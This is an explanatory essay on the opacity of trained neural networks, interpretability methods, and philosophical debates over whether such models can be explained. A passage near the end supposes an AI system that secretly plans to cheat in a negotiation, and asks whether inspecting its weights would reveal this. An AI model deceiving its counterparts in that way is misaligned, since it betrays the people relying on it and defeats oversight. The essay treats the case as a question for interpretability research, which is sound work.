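# Can black-box machine learning systems be understood?

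## What is visible in a trained model and what is not understood

Machine learning is a way of programming a computer by example. To make a program that tells cats from dogs, a developer collects labelled pictures, picks a general formula containing many adjustable numbers, and runs an automatic procedure that tunes those numbers until the formula gives mostly right answers. The developer does not write rules for telling the animals apart. The most successful formulas of this kind are neural networks, which are now used in image recognition, game-playing programs and language models (systems that produce text a fragment at a time).

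Anyone with a copy of a trained neural network can read every number in it and watch every step of its calculations. This makes the reputation of neural networks as black boxes a little odd, since engineers use that term for a device known only by its inputs and outputs. But people mostly lack an explanation, in ordinary terms, of why those numbers produce the behaviour they do. Some researchers and philosophers think more work will close this gap. Others suspect that some networks have no such explanation small enough for a person to grasp.

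### A chain of simple arithmetic

A network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a row of units. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a separate multiplier, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the total. A common rule is r(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The multipliers and constants are the network's weights, and the value a unit takes on a particular input is its activation. Language models also use other operations, such as multiplying activations by one another, but these are plain arithmetic too.

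Training changes a network's weights but not its layout. The procedure starts with random weights. Then, many times over, it measures the network's error on some examples, uses calculus to find which way to adjust each weight to reduce that error, and adjusts them all. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, find nothing opaque in this procedure, which students in a first machine-learning course often have to program themselves. As Zednik (2019) explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training data, but typically not the final weights. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the starting weights. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which one-bit changes led to vastly different trained networks.

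Once training stops, the same weights, input and arithmetic always give the same output. A language model can still give two different answers to the same question, partly by design. The network computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and separate software then draws one at random. The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, whose whole sequence follows from a starting number called the seed, so an operator who records either the seed or the draws can replay them.

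The rest of the variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can matter. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, whose sum can differ in its last binary digits depending on which numbers the machine adds first. Graphics chips split long sums into blocks, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the split changes with the number of other users' requests in the same batch. A fixed seed does not prevent this. When *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) sent fixed-seed queries to OpenAI's service thousands of times, the answers still occasionally diverged at a small number of positions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) therefore separates the remedies, with seeding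 for the sampling and, for the rounding, software that computes each request the same way whatever else is in the batch. *DiFR* (2025) notes that with such software, on one device and one implementation, a checker can rerun the model and test for exact equality, although commercial services often mix chips and programs. An engineer who controls the machine can thus repeat a run exactly without knowing why the model produced that answer.

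### A network small enough to read

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and two hidden units, meaning units between the input and the output:

y = r(x₁ + x₂) − 2r(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| x₁ | x₂ | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The first hidden unit holds the count of ones in the input, and the second holds any excess over one. Subtracting twice the excess from the count reduces a count of two to zero. This description is an explanation in the sense that matters here because it is more familiar than the arithmetic, and the results of the arithmetic follow from it.

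Now for any positive number c, r(cz) = c·r(z). So one can multiply everything that goes into a hidden unit by c, divide the weight that comes out of it by c, and change nothing in the output. Do this with 7 for the first unit and 0.3 for the second:

y = (1/7)·r(7x₁ + 7x₂) − (20/3)·r(0.3x₁ + 0.3x₂ − 0.3)

On the input (1, 1) the hidden units now hold 14 and 0.3 where they held 2 and 1, and the output is 14/7 − (20/3)(0.3) = 2 − 2 = 0, as before. The two formulas agree on every input, but nobody would recognise "exactly one of two" in a file containing 7, 7, 0, 0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.142857 and −6.666667. Since c could be any positive number, there are infinitely many such files, and ordinary training does not steer towards the one with simple numbers.

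A reader who knows the trick can undo it in a minute. But with millions of units, nobody knows in advance what a tidy version would look like, or whether one exists. Zednik argues that many large networks represent abstract properties of their data that do not map neatly onto single weights, so knowing those properties would help explain behaviour more than knowing the weights.

The explanation "exactly one of two" is true of the small network when each input is 0 or 1, as intended, but it doesn't hold for all numbers. If both inputs are 0.5, the output is 1, though neither input is 1. In general, the output depends on the sum of the inputs, s. It is 0 when s is below 0, equals s when s is between 0 and 1, and is 2 − s when s is above 1.

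### Two senses of "black box"

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from those that are proprietary. Her proprietary example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Outsiders cannot inspect COMPAS, but that does not mean it is complicated. Rudin reports that three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predict rearrest just as accurately. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, note that the documentation of COMPAS suggests that the system is secret but not too complex to follow.

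A court order could reveal how COMPAS works, but it would not help people understand a network whose weights anyone can download, because that network's computations are already visible and people still do not understand them. Many commercial language models are black boxes in both senses, because their workings are hidden from the public and not understood by the firms that hold the weights.

Burrell (2016) names three sources of opacity, which Doboszewski and Elder repeat: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Disclosure removes the first and education the second, but the third remains even for an expert with full access. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, considers only such experts, and quotes Burrell's diagnosis of a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

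### Predicting, tracing, explaining and controlling

People who claim to understand a system may mean that they can predict, trace, explain or control it, and they can have some of these abilities without the others.

A person can predict a model's outputs without looking inside it. Someone who has memorised the four rows of the table above can predict the small network perfectly on those inputs. For a large system, a simpler stand-in model can do much the same, but Rudin warns against treating the stand-in as an explanation. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin answers that race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a stand-in could use race to reproduce the predictions even if COMPAS did not use it. Such a stand-in would be accurate but not faithful,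 where faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes.

Creel grants that, at least in smaller networks, someone with the weights and a new image could trace the arithmetic from input to output, following the responses of thousands of units through the layers. It would still be unclear why the network had classified the image correctly, or how much each unit had contributed. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes a similar complaint by the physicist Steven Weinberg about a glass of water. A computer that followed every molecule would leave "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asked how anybody would recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

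The length of a computation is only part of what makes it hard to understand. In 1977 Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ) with a computer that ran for over a month, checking 1,834 graphs. No human can check that run step by step. Duede and Davey still call the program transparent to Appel and Haken, who devised its method and could say at each point which graph it was on and how it was testing that graph. Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network, trained on examples and never wrong in testing so far, that passes all 1,834 graphs in about a minute. A mathematician might be able to say which graph the network was processing, but not how it was evaluating that graph.

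An explanation can also help people control a network's behaviour. In the small network, changing the −2 to −1 makes the output 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Anyone with the explanation knows which number to change and by how much, and can work out that −20/3 must become −10/3 in the rescaled version. Developers can also change behaviour without an explanation, by retraining on new examples, but they then have to test the network to find out what else has changed.

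### Opaque to whom, and at what level

Most of the philosophical literature starts from a definition of opacity that Humphreys gave for computer simulations in science. A process is opaque to an observer X at a given time if X does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the facts about it that bear on knowing or justifying its result. It is essentially opaque to X if X could not come to know them all, "given the nature of X". Both forms of opacity are relative to an observer. A program can be opaque to a judge but not to its author, or opaque to its author only until the author learns more about it, so some philosophers locate the whole problem in the observer.

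"Could not" can be interpreted more or less strictly. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, takes it to mean that the observer cannot realistically overcome real limits, and Zednik counts time, money and computing power among those limits. On this reading, better tools can reduce what is essentially opaque, though they may not eliminate it.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds the definition too vague to settle cases. It leaves unclear which elements are relevant, and whether knowing an element means knowing that it is there, what it is for, or that its result is correct. If the elements are large steps, there are few enough for a scientist to know them, but if they are single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. The four-colour program is essentially opaque to all human beings if every step is relevant, but fully transparent to its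 programmers if only the procedure is. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. That suits trained networks better, since the usual complaint about them is that their outcomes are hard to understand, not that some of the additions may be wrong.

Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a system carries out, meaning the high-level rules that take it from input to output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with the actual hardware and data. One needs it to discover that a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a balloon-borne telescope, or that a busy server changed the order in which numbers were added. Creel holds that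 each kind of transparency can occur without the others.

A trained network lacks functional transparency. Textbooks describe the learning algorithm, but nobody has written down the procedure that the trained network carries out. There is some disagreement about structural transparency. Creel accepts that in smaller networks one can know how the algorithm is realised, but only in the sense that one can trace every unit. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, calls networks "fully transparent" as mathematics, yet takes Creel's account to imply that they lack structural transparency too, since nobody can say how the weights realise an algorithm that nobody has identified. Duede's reading seems better by Creel's own standard, which requires understanding how the code produces the result as well as being able to read it.

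### Looking for the missing algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover this procedure from a network's weights and activations. Four of its basic terms apply even to the small network.

A feature is a pattern of activations that represents something. In the small network, an activation above zero in the second hidden unit means that both inputs are 1. In large networks, a feature often spreads over many units, and researchers search for such patterns with auxiliary networks such as sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read specific information from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. For example, if the small network had a third hidden unit that copied x₁ and had an output weight of zero, a probe could read x₁ perfectly from that unit even though it had no effect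 on the output.

Researchers investigate what the network uses through interventions, which are deliberate changes to activations or weights that test whether behaviour changes as an explanation predicts. Holding the second hidden unit at zero on the input (1, 1) changes the output from 0 to 2, as predicted by the explanation that this unit subtracts the excess. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable step, such as the second hidden unit, its incoming weights and the −2 that follows it.

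For a network with two hidden units, this is enough to explain everything the network does. People disagree about whether the behaviour of the trained networks in actual use always has an explanation that a person could grasp, even if that person could see every weight and activation.

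## The view that opacity is only the observer's ignorance

Some people expect that researchers could explain any trained network with enough work. They usually argue from the general claim that a thing is mysterious only to people who do not yet understand it.

### The mind projection fallacy

In *Probability Theory as Logic*, the physicist Jaynes (1990) calls the denial of this claim the mind projection fallacy. He describes two forms of it. People may mistake something they imagined for a real property of nature, as when they believed that gods controlled the weather. Or they may mistake their own ignorance for a property of nature, and conclude from "I do not know the cause" that "there is no cause".

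Jaynes illustrates the error with events that seem to happen at random times. One could write a hundred different computer programs that each use a strict rule to calculate the time of the next event from the times of the earlier ones, and their output would have the same statistics as pure chance. Someone who saw only the output might claim that there was no rule. In Jaynes's view, the most anyone can conclude from an experiment is that nobody found a cause.

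His main target was the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that some individual events have no cause. Physicists still argue about that, but the answer does not matter for trained networks, because their arithmetic is deterministic.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, applied the idea to mysteries of every kind in *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* (2007), arguing that "ignorance exists in the map, not in the territory". His main example is vitalism, the theory that a special force called élan vital moves living bodies. Lord Kelvin thought the influence of life on matter "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Yudkowsky objects that the vitalists treated a gap in their knowledge as a substance, and that the force explained nothing, since a believer in it could not say in advance whether a moving hand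 would give off heat or absorb it.

People who call a network a black box are often right that nobody has found the explanation for what it did. But like élan vital, the phrase doesn't explain why the network did it, because it would fit any output equally well.

### Tycho's tables

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), by the pseudonymous essayist 1a3orn, applies this view to neural networks and states it as a general principle: "Nothing is inscrutable. Everything can be understood." A network's weights are usually stored in very large matrices, or grids of numbers. Yudkowsky and others had described networks as giant inscrutable matrices and suggested looking for a kind of AI that would be easier to understand. In response, 1a3orn imagines an astronomer in 1600 who looks at the tables of observations from Tycho Brahe's observatory, complains of "giant inscrutable movements", and recommends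 studying the stars some other way. That advice would have led astronomers away from the tables in which Kepler found his laws.

1a3orn attributes the difficulty to the complexity of what a network learns about, rather than to the matrices that hold it. Networks that learn to recognise images build detectors for lines, then curves, then eyes and faces, because images have that structure. A language model learns from text about everything that exists, might exist or could not exist, so its internal representations have to cover all of that. 1a3orn is highly confident that any system able to predict text as well as current language models will be very hard to interpret at first, whatever its design.

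The essay's list of early successes provides some evidence for this view. Researchers had found single units that responded to Pokémon or to Catholicism, altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and redirected a maze-solving network by changing one activation. None of this should have worked if matrices were inherently unreadable.

But the difficulty cannot come entirely from the subject matter. Rescaling the two-unit network that detects "exactly one of two" made it much harder to read, although both versions have learned the same thing. Part of interpreting a network is undoing such arbitrary differences in form.

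The argument is also less reassuring than the comparison with astronomy suggests. If the difficulty comes from the subject, a better design will not remove it, and 1a3orn admits that this could be very bad news for anyone who doubts that interpretability research will succeed in time. The comparison also relies on Kepler, whose search for a short description happened to succeed. An astronomer in 1600 could not have known that three laws would describe the planets' orbits.

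Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, makes a similar-sounding claim for a different reason. Kroll, a computer scientist, thinks that people who call a system impossible to understand make a category error, because they look for reasons in the machine instead of in the people who built and deployed it. Those people judged it fit for some purpose, and outsiders can ask on what grounds. Suppose a lender's model learns that well-dressed borrowers repay more often. Competent reviewers should reject the model because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and they can see this without tracing its arithmetic. If the builders ran a learning algorithm on data without asking what it ought to capture, Kroll calls the resulting obscurity a choice and the use of such a system malpractice.

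Kroll's claim that "no system is wholly inscrutable" is weaker than it sounds. He grants that learned systems are generally hard to understand as mechanisms, and that mathematical limits make some software difficult or impossible to examine. He adds that designers can avoid those limits by building something else. A bank could meet all his demands while using a network whose inner procedure nobody could describe.

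### "We designed and built them"

A bolder version of the view holds that no important knowledge is missing even now. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) borrow the term "mysterianism" from the philosophy of mind, where it means the belief that humans cannot understand the mind. They consider it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to say the same of machines that people made. They argue that engineers know a network's structure because they designed it, and also know its purpose and the mathematical function it is meant to approximate. A network may surprise its makers, but so may a pendulum or a database, and experts understand those. Guest and colleagues suspect that talk of mystery survives because it helps to sell AI.

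The complaint is older than current language models. Yarkoni, in *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, called the claim that we understand little of what networks represent "mysterian", and was surprised to hear it from people who plainly knew an enormous amount about the systems they studied. The philosopher Chirimuuta makes the narrower point that networks are not literally black boxes, because their builders know so much about their architecture and workings.

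All the knowledge that Guest and colleagues list is real, but it is incomplete. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies to networks the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between three ways to describe an information-processing system: by its goal, by the algorithm and representations with which it reaches that goal, or by the physical operations that carry the algorithm out. The list includes structure, which belongs with the operations, and purpose and target function, which belong with the goal. It omits the algorithm, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi say researchers typically do not know.

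Suppose two networks with the same layout have learned to identify multiples of three among the numbers from 1 to 999. One adds up the digits and checks the sum, while the other has in effect stored 999 answers. Both get every number in that range right, and their trainer knows the structure, purpose and target function of each. Given 1,002, the first network is still right, but the second has no stored answer. The trainer can't work out which network is which from anything on Guest and colleagues' list. Somebody has to test the networks on new numbers or look inside them.

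Understanding a million units takes more than understanding one, even though they all do the same thing. The two-unit network shows why. A single unit computes r(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where r turns negative totals into zero. To detect "exactly one of two", it would have to output 0 on (0, 0), which requires b ≤ 0, and 1 on both (1, 0) and (0, 1), which requires w₁ + b = 1 and w₂ + b = 1. Its total on (1, 1) would then be w₁ + w₂ + b = 2 − b, which is at least 2, but the correct output is 0. So no choice of weights lets one unit do the task. Two units can do it only because of how the output combines them, and someone could understand each unit perfectly without knowing how that works.

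The pendulum is a poor comparison for the same reason. Its equation of motion is short, and physicists who know it understand the pendulum even when they cannot predict its swings. The corresponding equation for a large network contains billions of constants that nobody chose. Guest and colleagues may well be right that some companies profit from making their systems seem mysterious, but this has no bearing on whether anybody knows the algorithm.

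### From ignorance to understanding

The general argument, with its steps written out, runs like this:

1. To call something mysterious is to say that some observer lacks knowledge about it.
2. Everything that determines a trained network's behaviour is open to inspection.
3. So the opacity of a network consists only in what its observers do not yet know.
4. So its observers can remove that opacity.

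The last step does not follow from the others. Whether a load is too heavy to lift depends on the lifter, but that does not mean somebody can lift a locomotive. Similarly, opacity can be relative to an observer, as in Humphreys's definition, and still be permanent for every observer who will ever exist.

A message encrypted with a modern cipher and a secret key of 256 binary digits provides a clean test of the argument. An eavesdropper has a perfect copy of the encrypted text and knows exactly how the cipher works. Anyone with the key can read the text at once, so the eavesdropper lacks only knowledge. But there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 10⁷⁷, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. (Nobody has proved that the ciphers in daily use have no shortcut, but decades of attempts have not produced a usable one.) If the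 key counts as recoverable in principle, all three premises hold with "the encrypted text" in place of "the network's behaviour", but the conclusion is false for any eavesdropper with a real computer.

Jaynes writes that an experimenter who faces data from a complicated hidden rule has "almost no chance" of discovering the rule by collecting more data. He argues that the experimenter should not then deny that the rule exists, but he does not promise that anyone will find it.

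Encryption can hide the meaning of a computation even from the owner of the computer, who can log every operation. In homomorphic encryption, the computer adds and multiplies encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and only the holder of the key can read the result. Ruthenis, in *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, compares researchers' present position with the owner's, since by default looking at a network's activity gives them little more insight into its algorithms.

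The comparison with encryption is too pessimistic about networks in some respects. Cryptographers design ciphers to resist reading, whereas networks are hard to read because training doesn't make them readable. An eavesdropper with half of the right key gets gibberish, but a researcher who works out one circuit has learned something even if the rest stays obscure. A researcher can also change an activation and watch what happens. On the other hand, the eavesdropper knows that a readable message exists, while the researcher has no such assurance. Encryption shows that the argument is invalid, but it doesn't show how far researchers can get with any particular network.

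### What sort of ignorance it is

The hope of understanding a system depends on why the observer does not understand it. Sometimes nobody has looked, and more work or better tools can remedy that kind of ignorance. 1a3orn notes that researchers had not worked out what the vast majority of the weights in models like GPT-4 did, and Ruthenis adds that a model with a new architecture would start out almost entirely unexplored.

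Sometimes people have examined a system but lack the concept they need to understand it. A dissector who had never heard of cells or biochemistry could study a hand for years without learning why the muscles move. The computer scientist Robin Hill, writing in *Communications of the ACM* in 2023, suspects that image recognition presents a similar problem. People search a dog classifier for units that represent a wet nose, ears or fur because they would name those features themselves. Hill asks why a machine should use them. Western societies once explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, and nobody would expect to find those categories in a network.

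Hill concludes that networks are "white boxes", whose workings we know exactly, and that our mistake is expecting to understand them in familiar terms. Hill agrees with Yudkowsky that the mystery lies in the observer, but offers much less hope of removing it. Hill leaves open whether people could learn unfamiliar terms, as the dissector's successors did with cells and molecules.

A third obstacle is the size of the search. Even when each step of a computation is clear and a short answer exists, finding that answer may take longer than anyone has, as it can for an eavesdropper trying to decrypt a message. Faster computers and better methods reduce the time needed, but not necessarily by enough.

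There may be no short account of how a black-box system works. A record of a thousand tosses of a fair coin will almost certainly have no description much shorter than the record itself. Someone who has memorised the record and learned that nothing shorter will reproduce it knows everything about it, but still has no explanation of it if an explanation must be shorter or more familiar than the thing it explains.

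This last case is a stronger objection to the view than encryption is. The encrypted message was opaque because the observer lacked knowledge, and the view was wrong only in assuming that the observer could acquire it. With the coin tosses, no knowledge is missing. The length of the shortest description is a fact about the record and the language of the description. So if some networks resemble the record, their opacity is not only the observer's ignorance. Nothing in Jaynes or Yudkowsky rules this out, because their principle concerns what people may infer from their own confusion. It rules out concluding that no short explanation exists because one can't find it, but it doesn't justify concluding that there must be one.

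### Explanatory optimism

The argument therefore needs a further premise about networks themselves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state one in their principle of explanatory optimism, the conjecture that "the generalising algorithms learned by neural networks are human-understandable".

A network generalises when it uses regularities in its training data to handle new cases. The principle therefore covers the digit-adder but not the network that stored 999 answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models sometimes memorise or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb, so even if the principle is true, parts of a network's behaviour may have no interesting explanation.

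They separate the principle from another claim, which they defend at more length, that a network contains something for researchers to discover. They call this the ur-explanation, the ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They argue that the world contains regularities, that training data inherit them, and that a network can succeed on new cases only to the extent that it has captured some of them. Regularities make possible a description shorter than the full list of cases.

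This is a good reason to expect that networks which generalise are not entirely like the coin tosses. But a description shorter than the full list of cases might still run to millions of pages, and a short description is not always clear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out that a compressed zip file does not obviously give more understanding than the original. They call it a conjecture that a compressible algorithm will be one a person can grasp.

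They also argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the principle holds. That may be right, but it isn't evidence for the principle. A search for oil can succeed only if there is oil, but that doesn't show there is any.

The claim that there is an ur-explanation also matters because it gives explanations something to be true of. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that the values it gives for each layer closely match the network's activations there. A table of the four right answers would not faithfully explain the two-unit network, because it gives the outputs but no values for the hidden units. The account in terms of a count and an excess is faithful, because the hidden units hold exactly those two numbers.

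In the rescaled version, however, they hold 7 times the count and 0.3 times the excess. Taken literally, the definition makes the same explanation unfaithful to a network that works in the same way. We can fix this by allowing a translation between the activations and the quantities in the explanation, here division by 7 and by 0.3. The translation must be fairly simple, because an arbitrarily complicated one could do the computation itself, and the match would then show little about the network.

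### White box or black box

Much of this disagreement has been about terminology. In *AI is easy to control*, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose call neural networks white boxes because whoever runs one can read and overwrite everything inside it. Programmers similarly call a test "white box" when the tester is allowed to look at the code.

This access is valuable. 1a3orn compares networks with a brain, whose cells fire at irregular times, and with hypothetical machines that would store their weights in physical components instead of digital files. Reading the strength of even one connection in such a machine could be a massive undertaking. Reading an ordinary network's weights only requires opening a file, and training relies on the same access.

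Critics answer that having a network's weights is different from understanding what goes on inside it. The post *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* describes a "huge gap" between the two. It counts having the weights as a reason for hope and grants that people can probably work out what is happening inside AIs, but adds that the slow pace of interpretability research weakens this hope. One can therefore believe that opacity is only the observer's ignorance and still expect that ignorance to last a long time.

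Ruthenis still calls models black boxes, but only "relative to us" and not relative to the training procedure, which acts on every part of the computation. The comparison is a little strained, because the training procedure does not understand anything and needs no description of the resulting algorithm.

In a comment on the same post, 1a3orn asks how much understanding Ruthenis is demanding. If it means reducing many interacting causes to a simple diagram with a few labelled parts, then people do not understand the weather, rocket exhaust or probably their own immune systems, yet they still fly in aeroplanes. Engineers can design a rocket without being able to steer its exhaust after ignition, and developers can similarly shape a model through its training data without being able to edit the result by hand. This is a reasonable defence of control without explanation, but it gives up much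 of the claim that "everything can be understood", because 1a3orn allows that some things have no simple diagram and counts them as understood by a looser standard.

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the American president in 2023, and later the British Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Researchers working on the problem at leading AI companies rejected the claim.

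In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) proposed dropping the terms "black box" and "white box" and saying directly what each side already accepts. Both sides accept that developers can see a network's weights and adjust them by training. They also accept that if somebody asks why a language model produced one answer rather than another, it might take decades of work to give a reasonable and intuitive reply.

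## The view that some learned models cannot be explained

Some people argue that many learned models have no explanation that a person could follow, so even decades of research would not produce one. Their reasons are largely independent, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

### Complicated subjects

In a 2020 essay, a developer who worked on explainable models suggested that most problems worth giving to machine learning may have no explanation short enough to be useful. Suppose a bank's model advises lending a customer, Steve, at most $14,200. The model has used his transactions, his browsing history, twenty years of video of him walking into the bank, and the records of millions of other borrowers. A true explanation of that amount would involve hundreds of billions of weights and their interactions, and Steve might need ten or twenty years of training to follow it.

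The developer compared this with particle physics. Physicists reduce hundreds of petabytes of measurements to the claim that a particle called the Higgs boson exists. Anyone who wants to know the grounds for that claim, including what data would have changed the physicists' minds, must spend years learning the theory and the statistics. Most people never do, and say that scientists understand physics on the grounds that specialists vouch for it and the resulting technology works. Lending may be no simpler than physics, and few people will spend twenty years learning, for example, why a picture in an advertisement for hiking poles appeals to Slovenians over 54.

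This is a fair warning against expecting a one-line answer. But physicists do have an explanation of the Higgs boson. They can define it in a few pages, and a student can check each part of the reasoning after years of study. One reader objected that needing years of study is different from having to take in 33 million terms before anything becomes clear, but considered the difference one of degree. Nobody has shown which of these two cases the loan model resembles. The amount of data doesn't settle the question, because Tycho's tables were also long.

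The developer added that an explanation may satisfy only some people. A thousand pages of biology and statistics would give good grounds for taking a vaccine, but most people who take one rely on authority. In another example, a model detects cancer slightly better from a protein cluster that looks harmless than from one that looks ugly and black. A person might reject the true explanation because it looks wrong. A commenter answered that this model is explainable and that some people merely dislike the explanation. That seems right, since an explanation can be clear without persuading anyone.

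### Inputs that nobody can try

In the comments, the developer and a reader argued about whether complete access to an algorithm is enough to know everything about it. The reader imagined two advanced AI systems negotiating a deal, each able to inspect the other's weights and activations, and asked whether either could find out that the other planned to cheat. The developer thought that anyone with complete access could learn anything they wanted about the algorithm, since a decision to cheat must be somewhere in the weights.

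The reader accepted only that one can copy the system, give the copy a particular history and see what it does. This requires enough computing power and tests only that history. A negotiator cares about every situation that may arise, and may have no precise definition of cheating to test for. The developer then narrowed the claim to particular outputs.

No bank can run its model on every possible customer file. Even if Steve's file contained only 300 yes-or-no facts, there would be 2³⁰⁰ possible files, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

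Even a rule simple enough to memorise may leave this gap. One such rule halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Repeating the rule has eventually led to 1 from every starting number tried, but nobody has proved that it always will.

Still, people can know things about inputs they never try. The two-unit network that detects "exactly one of two" never gives an output above 1, whatever numbers go in. This follows from the account of how its output rises and then falls as the sum of the inputs grows. An explanation lets someone draw such a conclusion without running every case. The reader's argument therefore shows that access is not enough but leaves open whether an explanation exists.

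### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram (2024), in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, gives a more technical argument based on what he calls computational irreducibility. A computation is irreducible if nobody can get its result substantially faster than by carrying out its steps.

A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), that all change together. In the automaton known as rule 30, a cell becomes black if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces these rows, written from the leftmost black cell to the rightmost:

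| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 |
| 2 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 110010001 |
| 5 | 11011110111 |

The middle cells run 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and continue with no obvious pattern. To find the middle cell at step one million, people work through the earlier steps, because nobody knows a much faster way. According to *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011), we do not know whether shortcuts exist for such automata, or how to look for them systematically.

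A system's complicated appearance is weak evidence that it cannot be explained. Under a different rule, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. The resulting pattern of nested triangles looks intricate, but algebra shows that at step 1,048,576 (2²⁰) exactly two cells are black, each 1,048,576 places from the starting cell.

Wolfram suspected that trained systems get their abilities from irreducible computations, and he trained some that were simple enough to draw. One was a cellular automaton with three colours, whose rule lists 27 outcomes. He wanted a pattern that dies out after exactly 40 steps, so his program repeatedly changed one outcome at random and discarded the change if it moved the result further from that goal. Different runs found different rules that worked, but Wolfram could see no clear procedure in any of them for stopping at 40.

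Wolfram then let each cell use either of two rules at each step, as a rough analogue of a network's separate weights. A person can make a pattern last exactly 50 steps by placing the second rule at one well-chosen spot. Random mutation normally missed this solution and found messier ones. When he built arrays for logical functions by standard engineering methods, he could follow how they worked, but they were considerably larger than the ones the search had found.

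He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were available. He therefore expects no general narrative explanation of what a trained system does, and he thinks that forcing such systems to be understandable would make them much less powerful.

These experiments show that a search can succeed without producing anything readable. They are weaker evidence that the successful systems contain irreducible computations, which Wolfram infers largely from how complicated they look. His own results also include an exception. When he replaced random mutation with a search that always took the single best change, starting from a uniform array, it reached the target lifetime by a route he calls very "mechanical". So the mess came partly from the method of search. (On the harder task of learning a numerical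 function, the same method got stuck.)

The 40-step task is also an odd model of learning, because the automaton only has to succeed from one starting row. It has no new cases to handle and no regularity to capture. This objection does not apply to everything Wolfram built. His miniature language model, for instance, continued a sine wave far beyond its training data.

Irreducibility also concerns the time a computation takes, not the length of its explanation. Rule 30 may be irreducible, yet one sentence states it completely. Large networks present nearly the opposite problem, because anyone with the right computer can run one and quickly get an answer, but nobody has a short statement of what it does.

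### Regularities in irreducible systems

An irreducible computation can contain useful regularities. In the table, every row from step 2 onwards begins 1, 1, 0, and the fourth cell alternates between 0 and 1. The rule guarantees that this pattern continues, so we can tell that the row at step one million begins 1, 1, 0, 0 without computing the rows in between.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for more general regularities by coarse-graining, which means grouping cells into blocks and keeping only a summary of each block. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) describes their test, in which summarising the starting row and then applying a new, simpler rule must give the same result as running the original rule and summarising at the end.

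For example, suppose the cells are grouped in pairs, and a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. A pair is full if both its cells are black. After two steps, a pair is full only if it and both neighbouring pairs were full at the start. The pairs therefore follow their own rule, and one can predict them without tracking single cells.

That example was already easy, but Israeli and Goldenfeld also found such summaries for irreducible automata. One of these is a universal computer, which can run any program encoded in its starting row. Their longer study, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, adds that people usually need only coarse-grained or statistical information about a complex system.

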